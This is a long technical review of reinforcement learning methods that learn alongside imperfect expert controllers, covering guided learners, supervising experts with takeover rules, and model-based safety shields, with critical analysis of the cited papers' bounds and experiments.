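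EDGE needs the most computation per step because every critic has to score both proposals, which roughly doubles the time it takes to select an action. Its two extra settings, κ and τ, also need tuning for each task. Across the four tasks, the chosen values differed by a factor of more than 30 for κ and 50 for τ. A search with 30 trials, 20 seeds and a million steps per run takes up to 600 million steps for one method on one task. That many steps can't be run on a real furnace or aircraft, so getting the reported returns requires a simulator good enough to tune on.

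None of the five mechanisms checks an action against a safety requirement. For their experiments on real arms, Hu and colleagues added limits on the gripper's position and rotation, set from the range of the human demonstrations plus a margin. Crossing a limit ended the episode with no reward. In the cloth task, they also had to block off the space under the hook because the arm hit the hook whenever it went there.

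## Guided learners with an undertuned, biased or noisy expert

The experts in the clean comparison were mediocre, but they worked as designed. On a real plant, the machine may have worn since its controller was tuned, and the commands or sensors may be inaccurate. Berthelot and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with added faults. On the aircraft task, the faults changed the ranking. The method with the best clean score was the most fragile when the expert was undertuned, and the one with the worst clean score was the most robust to bias and noise.

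### What the sweep changed, and by how much

Berthelot and colleagues undertuned the expert during training, and added action bias and observation noise only at deployment. The sweep covered 167 combinations of task, method, fault and fault strength, with 50 training runs each. Every run lasted 300,000 steps instead of the million in the clean study.

The spread σ measures the strength of a fault. For undertuning, the strength discussed in most detail is σ = 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. If the draws are normal and the logarithm is natural, a typical gain is about 1.6 times too large or too small, and one in twenty is off by a factor of more than 2.7. For action bias, the cited strength is σ = 0.25 on Plane3DCircle, where each control runs from −1 to 1, so a typical offset is an eighth of the full range.

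Each run draws its own offset, and some runs get almost none. The interquartile mean drops the worst quarter of the runs, which probably includes many of those with the largest offsets. The scores therefore reflect performance under a typical offset and give little information about performance under a large one.

The shorter runs also make it misleading to compare the sweep with the million-step scores. On Plane3DCircle with a healthy expert, EDGE averaged 6,230 after 300,000 steps, which is the fair baseline for the sweep, and more than 9,300 after a million.

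The abstract places the expert's undertuning at deployment, but the description of the sweep and the decision rule place it in training. Training must be correct for the main finding, because that learner no longer uses the expert at deployment, so undertuning the expert then could not affect it.

### Does the expert still act after training?

An offset in the expert's commands can do direct harm only if those commands still reach the machine. By design, the methods differ in this:

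| Method | Expert's part in the finished controller | Steps on which its offset matters |
|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | None | None |
| JSRL-training-time | None | None |
| JSRL-curriculum | None, if the curriculum has finished | None |
| IBRL | Acts when its proposal scores higher | Those steps |
| EDGE | Acts on a share of steps, if the gate stays on | Those steps |
| Residual SAC | Part of every command | All steps |

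Action bias should affect Residual SAC on every step but leave JSRL-training-time's return unchanged, because JSRL-training-time has no expert left to bias at deployment. Yet Berthelot and colleagues report that on Plane3DCircle, Residual SAC was the only method that kept a positive return under deployment-time faults, and they cite the action-bias test as evidence.

There are at least three possible explanations. The clean return of JSRL-training-time may already have been negative after only 300,000 steps. The evaluation may let the expert act even for methods that are supposed to have stopped using it. Or the software may add the offset to every command the machine executes, whichever controller proposed it. The description of the sweep mentions an offset on "the expert's executed action", which does not show which explanation is correct.

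The sweep includes plain SAC, which never uses an expert, so its scores offer a simple check. If they change with the strength of the bias, the offset is reaching the learner's own commands. Berthelot and colleagues have published their code, so others can also trace where the offset enters. Until someone does, it is safer to read the action-bias results as describing a faulty actuator than a faulty expert.

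### Warm-start data from a bad expert

JSRL-training-time suffered most from undertuning. If its expert is badly tuned during the warm start, the learner begins with a record of bad control and gets no further help after the handover. Berthelot and colleagues call this *warm-start buffer poisoning*.

They tested it on Plane3DCircle by comparing JSRL-training-time with EDGE at undertuning σ = 0.5:

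| Controller | Training steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| EDGE, healthy expert | 300,000 | 6,230 |
| Tuned expert alone | none | 4,766 |
| EDGE, undertuned expert | 300,000 | −4,745 |
| SAC, no expert | 1,000,000 | −6,099 |
| JSRL-training-time, undertuned expert | 300,000 | −6,590 |

The gap of 1,845 points between the two methods is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but both controllers fail. The tuned autopilot alone scores more than 9,000 points higher than either. The per-step reward is a product of two factors, each raised to the tenth power, so it cannot be negative. The negative totals must come from another term, presumably a crash penalty, and both controllers probably crash on many flights.

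It is less clear that the expert's data harmed learning. SAC does not imitate the actions in its buffer, so a record of bad control is still correct information about how the aircraft responds. But an undertuned autopilot that soon crashes provides no examples of steady circling, so after the handover the learner faces the same exploration problem that plain SAC fails to solve. The return of −6,590 is close to plain SAC's −6,099, as one would expect if the warm start had neither helped nor harmed.

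CheetahRun is better evidence of actual harm. JSRL-training-time lost most of its clean score there under the same fault, and no other method that used the expert had a comparable drop. Plain SAC reaches 667 on this task in a million steps without help, so a useless warm start should have done little more than slow the learner down. A direct test would be to empty the buffer at the handover and continue training. If the learner then did better, the old data would be the cause of the drop.

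Berthelot and colleagues say undertuning favours methods that keep falling back on the expert in every state, naming EDGE and JSRL-curriculum. This explanation is odd because the expert is the undertuned part, and JSRL-curriculum uses it only for the first steps of each episode. A more likely reason for EDGE's advantage is that its critics compare the learner's and expert's proposals throughout training, so the learner can gain control wherever the expert's proposals lead to poor results. JSRL-training-time makes no such comparison and follows the expert for the whole warm start, however poor the results are.

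Operators can catch this fault easily, because they can see the expert's return during the warm start, before the learner takes over. If an autopilot that normally scores 4,766 is crashing, they have no reason to keep collecting its data.

### Why a bounded correction kept a positive return

The bound on the correction that limited the performance of Residual SAC on the clean aircraft task also limits the damage a network can do when its input is noisy. If the correction can be at most 0.3 in either direction on a control that runs from −1 to 1, noise in the network's input can change the command by at most 0.6, compared with 2 for a network that sets the whole command.

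The expert supplies the rest of the command and has its own feedback. If an offset pushes the aircraft off course, the autopilot measures the error and steers against it, and its integral term can remove a constant offset. A learned controller that met no such offset in training may have no comparable way to correct for it.

For observation noise, this explanation assumes that the expert's measurements stay accurate. Berthelot and colleagues describe the noise as an error in the agent's observation. If the expert reads a clean signal in the simulator, the test favours the method that relies on the expert most. On a real aircraft, both controllers might well read the same sensor, and the autopilot would then pass on the noise multiplied by its gains.

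The sweep also omits the most useful comparison, the expert alone under the same bias. A positive return is weak evidence of robustness when the unbiased autopilot scores 4,766. If the biased autopilot still beats Residual SAC, the learned correction adds nothing and the robustness comes entirely from the autopilot.

*A New Quaternion-Joint Cable-Driven Redundant Manipulator Configuration and its Control Through FABRIK* (June 2026) describes a cable-driven robot arm with a learned correction added to its base controller. The correction could change each cable by up to 20 mm per step, about 28% of its range, and it trained with five times the normal noise in the joint sensors. The arm performed worse with the correction than with the base controller alone. The comparison was uneven, because the base controller's test had easier starting states and less noise, and the paper presents the learned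 part only as a proof of concept. Still, the result suggests that limiting the size of a correction does not guarantee the performance of the controller underneath.

Using SAC as the common algorithm may also have affected the noise results. *ARCUS-H*, an evaluation posted on a Hugging Face forum, compared SAC with TD3, another algorithm that learns from a replay buffer. Under observation noise, SAC policies collapsed in 92.5% of cases and TD3 policies in 61.0%. The post attributes the difference to SAC's bonus for random behaviour, but the algorithms differ in other ways, and an unreviewed forum post is weak evidence. If the difference is real, part of the fragility that Berthelot and colleagues measured comes from SAC itself, and the same guidance methods might work better under noise with another algorithm.

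### The decision rule and the evidence for each row

Berthelot and colleagues turn their results into advice that depends on expert quality, on whether an episode can end early, and on the expected fault:

| Situation | Recommended | Advised against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert quality above about 90%, no early endings, no faults | Residual SAC | IBRL | FourTank only; small differences |
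| Expert quality below about 60%, no early endings, no faults | IBRL, JSRL-curriculum | Residual SAC | CheetahRun only; moderate differences |
| Early endings possible, no faults | JSRL-curriculum, EDGE | Residual SAC | Plane3DCircle only; strong against Residual SAC |
| Expert undertuned in training | JSRL-curriculum, EDGE | JSRL-training-time | Two tasks against JSRL-training-time; weak for EDGE |
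| Bias or noise at deployment | Residual SAC | None | Plane3DCircle only; unclear where the bias enters |
| Undertuning together with bias or noise | None | None | No method dominates |

The rule's warnings have better support than its recommendations. Residual SAC did finish far behind on the clean aircraft task, but the two methods that the rule recommends for such tasks, EDGE and JSRL-curriculum, came third and fourth. The rule neither recommends nor warns against the two leaders, JSRL-training-time and IBRL.

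The rule has a similar problem on FourTank. An operator following it would avoid IBRL, which scored 239.4, but not JSRL-curriculum or JSRL-training-time, which scored 239.0 and 237.2. Neither version of JSRL uses a critic to choose between two proposals, so the critic blind spot cannot explain their scores. Something else about learning beside a strong expert may be lowering all three methods' scores. The recommended method, Residual SAC, scored highest at 250.4. Its lead over the expert's 246 is smaller than the expert's standard error of about 10, so an operator could equally well keep the expert.

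Residual SAC gets a warning under the rule on CheetahRun because it finished 9% below IBRL, while EDGE, at 8% below, does not. Both still outperformed plain SAC by more than 10%, so the warning applies only where a better guided method is available.

The rule does not cover an expert with a quality of 80% when episodes cannot end early and nothing is faulty. GlassFurnace, one of the benchmark's four tasks, falls into this gap. Each of the other three tasks is the evidence for one of the clean rows, and Berthelot and colleagues wrote the rule after seeing the results. It therefore fits their data by construction, and nobody has yet tested it on a fifth task. Plane3DCircle is the only task where episodes can end early, and its expert is also weak, so the benchmark cannot separate the two effects.

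The empty last row may describe the most common case in practice, because a plant with an old controller and worn sensors is likely to have both bad gains and noisy measurements. Berthelot and colleagues found that different methods work better for undertuning than for deployment faults, so protecting against one may weaken protection against the other. The sensible first step here is to retune the expert and repair the sensors, because both faults are easier to fix than to compensate for through learning.

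No independent replication of the sweep seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Trusting the expert in some states and not in others

A recent alternative to a fixed handover is to adjust how much the expert acts during training. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide each episode into blocks of a fixed number of steps. The expert controls each block with probability λ, and the learner controls it otherwise. Training raises λ when the expert's blocks earn more reward than the learner's and lowers it when they earn less. A small penalty for using the expert also lowers λ when the two perform equally well.

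In tests on 34 tasks, λ fell to zero as the learner improved, and it fell faster with weaker experts. The underlying algorithm learns only from fresh experience, so a bad expert's data cannot stay in a buffer. Both properties make the method a plausible remedy for a bad warm start, although the experiments did not repeat the sweep. The method's imitation term still trains the learner to copy the expert during the expert's blocks. Affinita and colleagues acknowledge that copying a mediocre expert can hold the learner back, and they set the strength of this term separately for each benchmark.

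A single λ applies to the whole task. Suppose the expert's blocks earn 5 more than the learner's in 30% of situations and 3 less in the other 70%. The average difference is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.6, so λ falls, and the learner loses the expert's help even in the 30% of situations where it was valuable.

Two methods that predate EDGE avoid this by giving each state its own weight. At the 2024 NeurIPS conference, Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, presented RL-AR. It blends the actions of two controllers:

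a = β(s)·a_reg + (1 − β(s))·a_L

Here a_L is the learner's action, and a_reg comes from a *safety regularizer*, a controller that uses an approximate model of the system to plan several steps ahead within set safety limits. A small network outputs the weight β(s), which starts close to 1 in every state, so the regularizer begins with almost full control. Training then moves β towards the value that gives the blended action the highest critic score. If the learner becomes optimal in a state, β falls to zero there and the regularizer no longer affects the action.

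RL-AR resembles a residual method whose bound widens with experience. If a control runs from −1 to 1 and the regularizer commands −0.2, the blend can only lie between about −0.21 and −0.19 at β = 0.99, and between −0.44 and 0.16 at β = 0.7. At β = 0, the learner can reach the whole range. Residual saturation is therefore temporary, as long as β falls where it should.

Tian and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor, a pole balanced on a cart and two versions of blood-glucose control. They gave the regularizer a model whose parameters differed from the real system's, in some cases by more than 60%. They report that RL-AR stayed safe throughout training and ended with returns close to those of learners that ignore safety. A wrong model is similar to undertuning, so this is encouraging evidence about undertuned experts, but not about an offset in the commands or a noisy sensor.

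The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. Tian and colleagues prove that the blend's return differs from the regularizer's by at most a constant times (1 − β) times the distance between the two actions. The constant grows with the number of states and with 1/(1 − γ)². For 100 states, γ = 0.99, and rewards and sensitivities of size 1, the constant is a million. At β = 0.99 and a distance of 1, the bound is therefore 10,000, but the returns of any two policies in such a task can differ by at most 200. The guarantee also covers only return, so even a tight bound would not rule out violations.

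The design has two further risks. One network produces β for all states, so training on common states may also lower β in rare ones, where the learner is still poor. Also, a blend of two safe actions can be unsafe. If the regularizer steers left around a pillar and the learner steers right, an equal mixture drives straight into it. Methods that choose one of the two actions avoid this problem.

Centa and Preux, in *Soft Action Priors*, a 2023 conference paper, use the weight to adjust advice instead of commands. (Preux is also an author of the EDGE benchmark.) Their teacher never controls the machine. It assigns a probability to each action, and the learner receives an extra reward of

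ω(s) · log π₀(a | s)

where π₀ is the teacher's probability and ω(s) is a learned weight between 0 and 1. If the teacher gives an action a probability of 1%, the learner loses 4.6 points for taking it at ω = 1 but only 0.46 at ω = 0.1. The weight minimises the same prediction error as the critic, so it depends on how well the teacher's preferences account for the rewards in that state. The finished controller runs without the teacher, and a fault that the teacher develops later cannot affect it.

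Researchers usually simulate a bad teacher by randomly replacing good advice with bad at each step. Centa and Preux also argue that real teachers tend to be wrong in particular places, so they added tests in which the teacher gave bad advice in a fixed set of states. Over a thousand random grid mazes, their adaptive methods matched the best existing ones with a good teacher and beat them with a degraded one, by a margin that grew as the teacher got worse.

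Their distinction helps predict which faults in the sweep a state-dependent weight could handle. In the heated room, an expert with a gain of 1 instead of 4 gives commands that are wrong by three times the tracking error, so they are off by 0.3 when the tracking error is 0.1 and by 3 when it is 1. A learned weight could favor this expert near the target and exclude it far away. An expert with a constant offset of 0.25 is wrong by the same amount everywhere. Lowering its weight would reduce the effect of the offset but also the expert's help, while a learned correction of −0.25 would remove the fault entirely.

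## Letting an imperfect expert take over during training

None of the guidance methods stops the learner from crashing the machine during training. An expert can also act as a supervisor, letting the learner control the machine and taking over at any step where a rule rejects the learner's action.

A supervising expert must meet the same strict requirements as a fallback. The takeover rule also needs a sound basis for preferring the expert's action, because a badly tuned expert's corrections may be mistakes.

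### Rejecting actions that the expert would be unlikely to take

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated car with a method called EGPO. Their expert is a neural network that gives every action a probability density π_E(a | s). The learner proposes an action a_L, and the car executes it if

π_E(a_L | s) ≥ η.

Otherwise the car executes an action drawn from the expert. A higher threshold η leaves the learner less freedom.

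The method comes with a bound on training safety. Let F be the expected discounted number of failures during training, and let ε be an upper limit on the expert's chance of an unsafe action at any step. Then

F ≤ ε/(1 − γ) · [1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)]

where K is the size of the largest set of actions that the rule accepts in any state. The proof requires ε to hold in every state, including states that the expert would never have entered by itself. Few hand-tuned controllers come with such a figure.

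The bound is also useful only if the expert is extremely reliable. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the bracket comes to 120. An expert that errs once in 1,000 steps then gives F ≤ 12. If a crash ends the episode, F cannot exceed 1 anyway, so this bound adds no information. Lowering the bound to 0.1 requires an expert that errs at most once in 120,000 steps.

EGPO did much better in practice than this arithmetic suggests. The main expert completed 86% of its test drives. After about 200,000 training steps, or 11 hours of driving, the learner completed 85% without supervision, and it had caused almost no collisions during training.

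Peng and colleagues then repeated the training with two weaker experts, taken from earlier stages of the original expert's training, which completed 60% and 30% of test drives. The weaker the expert, the more safety costs the car incurred in training and the lower the finished learner's return. They hypothesize that an immature expert produces "chaotic intervention signals" that disrupt the learner's exploration.

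Another part of EGPO could produce the same result. On steps where the expert took over, an extra term in the critic's loss raises the value of the expert's action and lowers the value of the learner's. With a good expert, this helps a little: removing the term reduced the success rate from 85% to 80%. With an expert that fails on 70% of drives, the term trains the critic to prefer many bad actions. Repeating the weak-expert runs without the term would separate the two explanations.

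The rule also depends on how random the expert is, which has little to do with how good it is. Suppose two experts' commands follow normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.05. At η = 0.05, the rule accepts any action within 0.30 of the first expert's average command, but only within 0.16 of the second's. A learner that has correctly learned to cancel an action bias of 0.25 can act freely under the first expert but is overruled at every step under the second, although both experts have the same bias. A PID controller has no randomness, so an engineer would have to invent a spread for it, and that choice would determine how much the learner can correct.

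### When the learner comes to rely on rescue

A learner can exploit its supervisor. The reward that the expert earns after a takeover flows back into the critic's estimate for the action that provoked it, so a dangerous action can look valuable. EGPO therefore limits the number of interventions per episode. A penalty weight rises when the count goes over the limit and falls when it drops below, and a PID rule adjusts the weight. Peng and colleagues tested what happens without this limit, along with other changes. All the figures below come from test drives without the expert:

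| Version | Drives completed | Safety cost per drive | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete EGPO | 85% | 0.56 | 388 |
| No task reward, only a penalty for interventions | 79% | 0.43 | 380 |
| Takeover whenever a vehicle or the road edge is too close | 57% | 0.91 | 339 |
| No limit on interventions | 0% | 1.00 | 38 |

Without the limit, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road, where the expert had always taken over, and failed every test drive. An engineer who watched only the supervised car would have had trouble noticing the problem, because the expert was doing most of the driving.

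The version without a task reward shows how much a learner can pick up from interventions alone. This is useful if the expert is competent, but a biased expert's interventions would teach the learner to reproduce the bias.

### Comparing what each action leads to

Two years later, several of the same researchers dropped the requirement that the learner act like the expert. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car behind a slow vehicle, where the expert would stay behind and the learner tries to overtake. Under a likelihood rule, the expert takes over every time, so the learner never finishes overtaking and never discovers that it leads to a higher reward.

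Their method, TS2C, compares expected returns. The expert takes over if

V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a_L) > m

where V_E(s) is the return if the expert acts from now on, and Q_E(s, a_L) is the return if the learner's action comes first and the expert acts afterwards. (For a learner that chooses at random, the rule averages Q_E over its choices.) The margin m is the loss that the rule tolerates. Moving out to overtake costs little even if the expert then steers back, so the rule lets the learner try.

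The return of the combined controller then satisfies

J_mixed ≥ J_E − m/(1 − γ).

With the margin of 1.2 that Xue and colleagues used and γ = 0.99, the combined controller's return may fall 120 below the expert's, the equivalent of losing 1.2 points on every step. For the likelihood rule, they prove a limit on how far the combined return can fall below or rise above the expert's. That limit contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 here, so it is too loose to show that a poor expert holds the learner back, and the experiments are better evidence on that question.

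The safety bound needs the values to include a penalty of w for each unit of safety cost. If C is the expected discounted cost, then

C_mixed ≤ C_E + m/(w(1 − γ)) + (J_mixed − J_E)/w.

This bound starts from the expert's own cost, so an expert that crashes often gives a weak guarantee. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which claims a substantial safety guarantee unaffected by the teacher's own performance. The last term also loosens the bound as the learner starts to outperform the expert, even though the purpose of the method is to surpass a mediocre expert. If the combined controller earns 50 points more than the expert and w is 10, the bound allows 5 additional units of cost.

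Xue and colleagues took experts with high, medium and low performance from different stages of one training run. TS2C reached about the same test performance with all three within 200,000 steps. EGPO stayed close to the level of the medium and low experts and had higher training costs. Each result is an average over four random seeds.

EGPO was also tested on three standard simulated control tasks. It did best on a pendulum, which has only one control and whose expert needed small adjustments. It struggled on two walking and hopping robots, where good actions were far from the expert's. Residual saturation limits Residual SAC in the same way.

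The randomness problem also appeared with EGPO, which intervened more often and performed very poorly when the expert was a SAC policy, whose actions varied less than the usual expert's. TS2C was unaffected because it does not use the probabilities of the expert's actions, so it would suit a PID expert better than EGPO would.

### Where the value estimates come from

The TS2C bounds assume that Q_E is correct, but the software has to learn it. The expert first drives alone for 50,000 steps with some random variation in its actions, and ten value networks train on the data. The software averages their outputs to estimate Q_E. The expert also takes over when the outputs differ widely, since this suggests that the learner has reached an unfamiliar state.

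Handing control to the expert when the networks disagree assumes that the expert will do better than the learner there. But the networks disagree most in situations the expert has rarely encountered, where it may be no better than the learner. For example, a cautious driver who has never skidded may not know how to recover from a skid. Xue and colleagues mention an earlier method, RCMP, that requests advice when the learner's own estimates are uncertain, but it works only with a finite set of actions.

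After the warm-up, training no longer updates the expert's value networks. If the expert's actuator already has an offset during the warm-up, the networks learn the biased expert's actual returns, and the rule can account for them. An offset that develops later does not appear in the estimates, so the rule keeps giving control to an expert that no longer performs as estimated. The critic blind spot can also become permanent, because the networks' estimate of the learner's action would stay the same even if that action occasionally succeeded.

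The experts in these tests were partly trained networks. They are a reasonable stand-in for an undertuned controller, but the tests didn't include experts with a constant offset or a noisy sensor.

### Stepping in only when the learner adds risk

A return mixes speed, comfort and safety, so a rule based on it can call in the expert when nothing dangerous is happening. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, had already proposed a rule that looks only at danger. Let D(s, a) be the estimated probability of an eventual violation, discounted for delay, if the machine takes action a in state s and the expert acts afterwards. Their method, SAILR, lets the expert take over if

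D(s, a_L) − D(s, a_E) > θ.

The rule measures the risk that the learner's action adds. Suppose the expert would fail from some state with probability 0.30 and the learner's action raises this to 0.32. The added risk of 0.02 is below θ = 0.05, so the learner keeps control. A rule that blocked every action with a risk above 0.10 would hand control to the expert here, and the learner would lose useful experience for almost no gain in safety.

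The discounted probability of a violation under supervision is at most

D₀ + (θ + σ)/(1 − γ)

where D₀ is the expert's estimated risk at the start of an episode. The quantity σ measures how far the estimates can be too optimistic. At every state and action, D(s, a) + σ must be at least the risk that follows from looking one step ahead and using the same estimates there.

SAILR requires much less of the expert than EGPO does. The expert has to be safe when run from the starting states, but it can be useless elsewhere. It also doesn't need to earn any reward, and in one experiment it only braked.

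The guarantee instead depends on accurate estimates. With θ = 0, γ = 0.99 and an expert with a 1% risk at the start, the bound is 11% if σ, the estimation error per step, is 0.001. If σ is 0.01, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A generous threshold θ has the same effect. Wagener and colleagues used θ = 0.08 with learned estimates and θ = 0.2 on a simulated running robot. With γ = 0.99, the bound exceeds 100% at both settings, so the theorem does not explain the low violation counts in those experiments.

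SAILR also removes the learner's incentive to trigger takeovers. For the learner, the episode ends at the first takeover with a penalty, and it receives none of the reward the expert goes on to earn. This works only if every state has at least one action that the rule accepts. Otherwise, the learner may collect reward on the way to a state where every action triggers a takeover, and incur the penalty there.

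Caution can reduce performance. If P is the chance that the best possible policy would trigger a takeover, the learner's return may fall short of that policy's by up to 2P/(1 − γ), plus any error left by incomplete training. With P = 5% and rewards between 0 and 1, the first term is 10% of the maximum possible return.

### A braking expert and a model with half the mass

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot that earns reward for circling quickly at a radius of 5 but must stay within 2.5 of the centre line. The expert brakes until the robot stops. The software estimates an action's risk by simulating the action followed by braking.

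In one version, the simulation used a mass of 0.5 instead of the robot's actual mass of 1. The rule therefore overestimated how quickly the expert could stop the robot, though the expert itself had no fault. The robot's top speed is 2 and its brakes can apply a force of 1, so it needs a distance of 2 to stop from top speed. With half the mass, the simulation predicts a distance of 1. If the robot heads straight for the boundary at top speed, the rule calls in the expert at a distance of 1, and the robot crosses the boundary at a speed of about 1.4 with the brakes fully on.

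When the cost counted only actual violations, the number of violations in training kept growing, the policy became unstable, and both its return and its safety got worse. Most of these problems disappeared when Wagener and colleagues used a *shaped* cost, which starts to rise at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary and reaches its maximum at the boundary.

The shaped cost works like a safety margin. At speed v the real stopping distance is v²/2 and the predicted one is v²/4, so a margin of 0.5 covers the error up to a speed of about 1.4. At top speed the margin would have to be 1. An engineer can do the same calculation for a real machine, given a bound on the model's error. Model error is a more general problem for shields that rely on a model for every decision.

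The margin was needed even without a wrong mass. When the cost counted only actual violations, learned risk estimates also failed to keep training safe, and only the version with a correct simulation succeeded. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary is hard to approximate, and a small error in the predicted position can completely change the estimated risk. The biased model caused no similar problems on the running robot, where the software used the shaped cost and a mass of 12 instead of 14.

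### Learning from steps that someone else took

After a takeover, the training data contain actions from both the expert and the learned policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) can handle this because it learns from stored steps, but proximal policy optimisation (PPO) assumes that every action came from the current policy. If some came from the expert, PPO updates the policy as though the policy's own actions had led to the results.

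The usual correction, *importance sampling*, weights each step by the ratio of the probabilities that the two controllers give to the action. A PID controller issues one command per state and has no such probability, so the ratio is undefined. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, avoid the ratio altogether. They prove that the gradient of the combined controller's expected return is

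∇J_mixed = E[ (Σ 1[learner acts at t] · ∇log π(a_t | s_t)) · R ]

where π is the learner's policy, R is the return of the whole episode, and the bracket 1[…] equals 1 on steps where the learner acts and 0 on the others. Changing the learner's parameters doesn't change what the expert does in a given state, so the expert's steps drop out of the sum. Their rewards stay in R. If the learner acts on 80 steps of an episode and the expert on 20, only the 80 adjust the policy, but all 100 rewards determine in which direction.

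The result holds when the state alone triggers the takeover, as in *SafeExplorer*, where a recovery controller acts whenever a walking robot is too far from a normal standing pose. The allowed distance grows during training. In EGPO and SAILR, the learner's proposed action triggers the takeover. The formula would need another term for these methods, because changing the learner also changes how often the expert acts.

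SAILR cuts every episode at the first takeover and passes only the earlier steps, with the penalty, to the learning algorithm. It therefore doesn't have the bias that the formula corrects, although Daneshmand and colleagues write that it trains on mixed data without correcting for it. The drawback is that SAILR discards all the data from recoveries.

In simulation, SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer falls during training than plain PPO on HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), 43 times fewer on Ant (a four-legged robot) and 21 times fewer on a model of the Unitree Go1 robot dog. Its final reward was equal or better. These ratios mainly show the benefit of having a recovery controller, since plain PPO had none. They also leave out any falls during that controller's development.

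Ant is a better test of the correction and of an imperfect expert. The recovery controller failed there in 8.7% of interventions, more than 40 times as often as on HalfCheetah. SafeExplorer still reached the target performance in all ten training runs, while a version that treated the recovery steps as the learner's own reached it in two. Daneshmand and colleagues also train the learner to imitate the recovery controller, but only on successful recoveries, so that it doesn't learn to copy failed ones.

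### A threshold that follows the learner's safety record

A fixed threshold is likely to be too loose for a beginner or too strict for a competent learner. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, adjust it during training. Their task is changing lanes on a simulated motorway, and the teacher takes over when a safety cost crosses the current threshold. For a car at speed v with a gap of d to another vehicle, the cost is

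c = max(0, 1 − d/(T·v))

where T is the smallest acceptable time gap. If T is 2 seconds, a car at 30 metres per second with a gap of 45 metres has a cost of 0.25. The threshold depends on how safely the learner has driven recently, so the teacher withdraws as the learner improves.

The teacher learned to drive in a simpler environment, where its reward was the distance it covered. It has therefore never practised reaching a particular lane, and copying it too closely would hold the learner back. The method gives less weight to steps where the teacher's action poorly matched the learner's current policy. It also adds to the critic's target a term that favours the teacher's choices, and strengthens this term when safety gets worse.

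The method reduced the crash ratio by 75% and raised the average speed by 6.9% compared with a version of PPO that penalises safety costs. The adaptive threshold's contribution cannot be isolated from this comparison, because the method also includes changes to the critic and the weighting of the data.

The design assumes that the teacher drives more safely than the learner. If a faulty teacher causes some of the high costs, the design responds with more guidance from the same teacher. The method of Affinita and colleagues avoids this loop by comparing the rewards from the expert's blocks with those from the learner's. A safety version would compare violations after a takeover with violations in similar states where the learner kept control.

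A cost based on the current gap also reacts late, because it responds only after the gap has closed. The rules in EGPO, TS2C and SAILR check an action before the machine executes it.

### How a bad takeover rule shows in the logs

The intervention rate is the easiest quantity to monitor. In Xue and colleagues' tests, it fell quickly under TS2C once the learner began to act, but stayed high under EGPO. A rate that stays high means the learner isn't improving or the rule keeps rejecting good actions. A low rate is less informative, because the engineer can get one by setting a loose threshold. Xue and colleagues set theirs to keep the average rate below 5%.

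Daneshmand and colleagues also point out that an engineer can use training logs to count how often the recovery controller acted, but not how often the learner would have left the safe region without it. If the recovery controller takes over every time the learner reaches the edge of the region, the learner never experiences what would happen next, and so never learns to recover. This may be acceptable if the recovery controller stays in place permanently, as Daneshmand and colleagues intend.

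If the expert won't stay in place after training, the learner needs regular tests without supervision, in a simulator. On the running robot, Wagener and colleagues tried a simple rule that ended the episode if a body part was predicted to leave its permitted height range at the next step. Training produced no violations, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe on its own. They think the rule probably left some states with no acceptable action, so the learner couldn't find a safe alternative.

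Chaotic signals show up as rapid switching between the two controllers in similar states. Observation noise can cause this even when the expert is well tuned. In the heated room, thermometer noise of 0.1 made the command of an expert with K = 4 jitter by 0.4. Suppose EGPO's rule supervises a learner there with the accepted band of 0.30, and only the expert reads the noisy thermometer. A learner that always outputs the expert's average command would needlessly lose control on about 46% of steps. Querying the rule many times in one simulated state, with fresh noise each time, would reveal the problem before training starts.

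Timers can reduce the switching. A commitment period keeps the expert in control for a minimum number of steps, which gives it time to complete a recovery. A cooldown period then stops it from taking over again for a while. A cooldown is reasonable when the expert only gives advice, but it would leave the machine unprotected if the learner got into danger just after regaining control. A rule that guards against violations should therefore be exempt from the cooldown.

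## Building a shield from a model that may be wrong

A supervising expert's takeover rule compares the learner's action with what the expert would do or achieve. A shield can instead use a model of the machine to compute how likely each action is to end in a violation. This shield doesn't need an expert, but its guarantee holds only if the model is right.

### From a requirement to a list of blocked actions

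Engineers first write the safety requirement in a form that software can check, usually as a set of states the machine must never enter. They then model the part of the system that matters for this requirement by specifying its states, its actions and the probability of each next state. For example, a collision model of a delivery robot needs positions and speeds, but not the value of the parcels.

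The software uses this model to compute the risk of every action. Let ρ(s, a) be the probability of a violation if the machine takes action a in state s and the safest available actions afterwards, and let ρ*(s) be the lowest such risk in state s. Then

ρ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ρ*(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the model's probability of each, and ρ* is 1 in every unsafe state. The software starts with ρ* = 0 in all other states and applies the formula repeatedly. After k rounds, ρ(s, a) is the risk of a violation within the next k steps.

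Suppose an action crashes the robot immediately with probability 0.03 and puts it on a wet floor with probability 0.2. If the safest move on the wet floor has a risk of 0.10, and there is no other danger, the action's risk is 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.05. If the learner instead makes a move there with a risk of 0.50, the actual risk is 0.13. The computed risk is correct only if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on.

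Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to set the limit. An absolute threshold blocks every action with a risk above a fixed value. In a dangerous state this could block everything, so the shield then allows the safest action. A relative threshold allows an action if

δ · ρ(s, a) ≤ ρ*(s)

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may have up to twice the lowest available risk. If the safest action has a risk of 0.10, the limit is 0.20. If some action has no risk at all, the rule blocks every action that has any.

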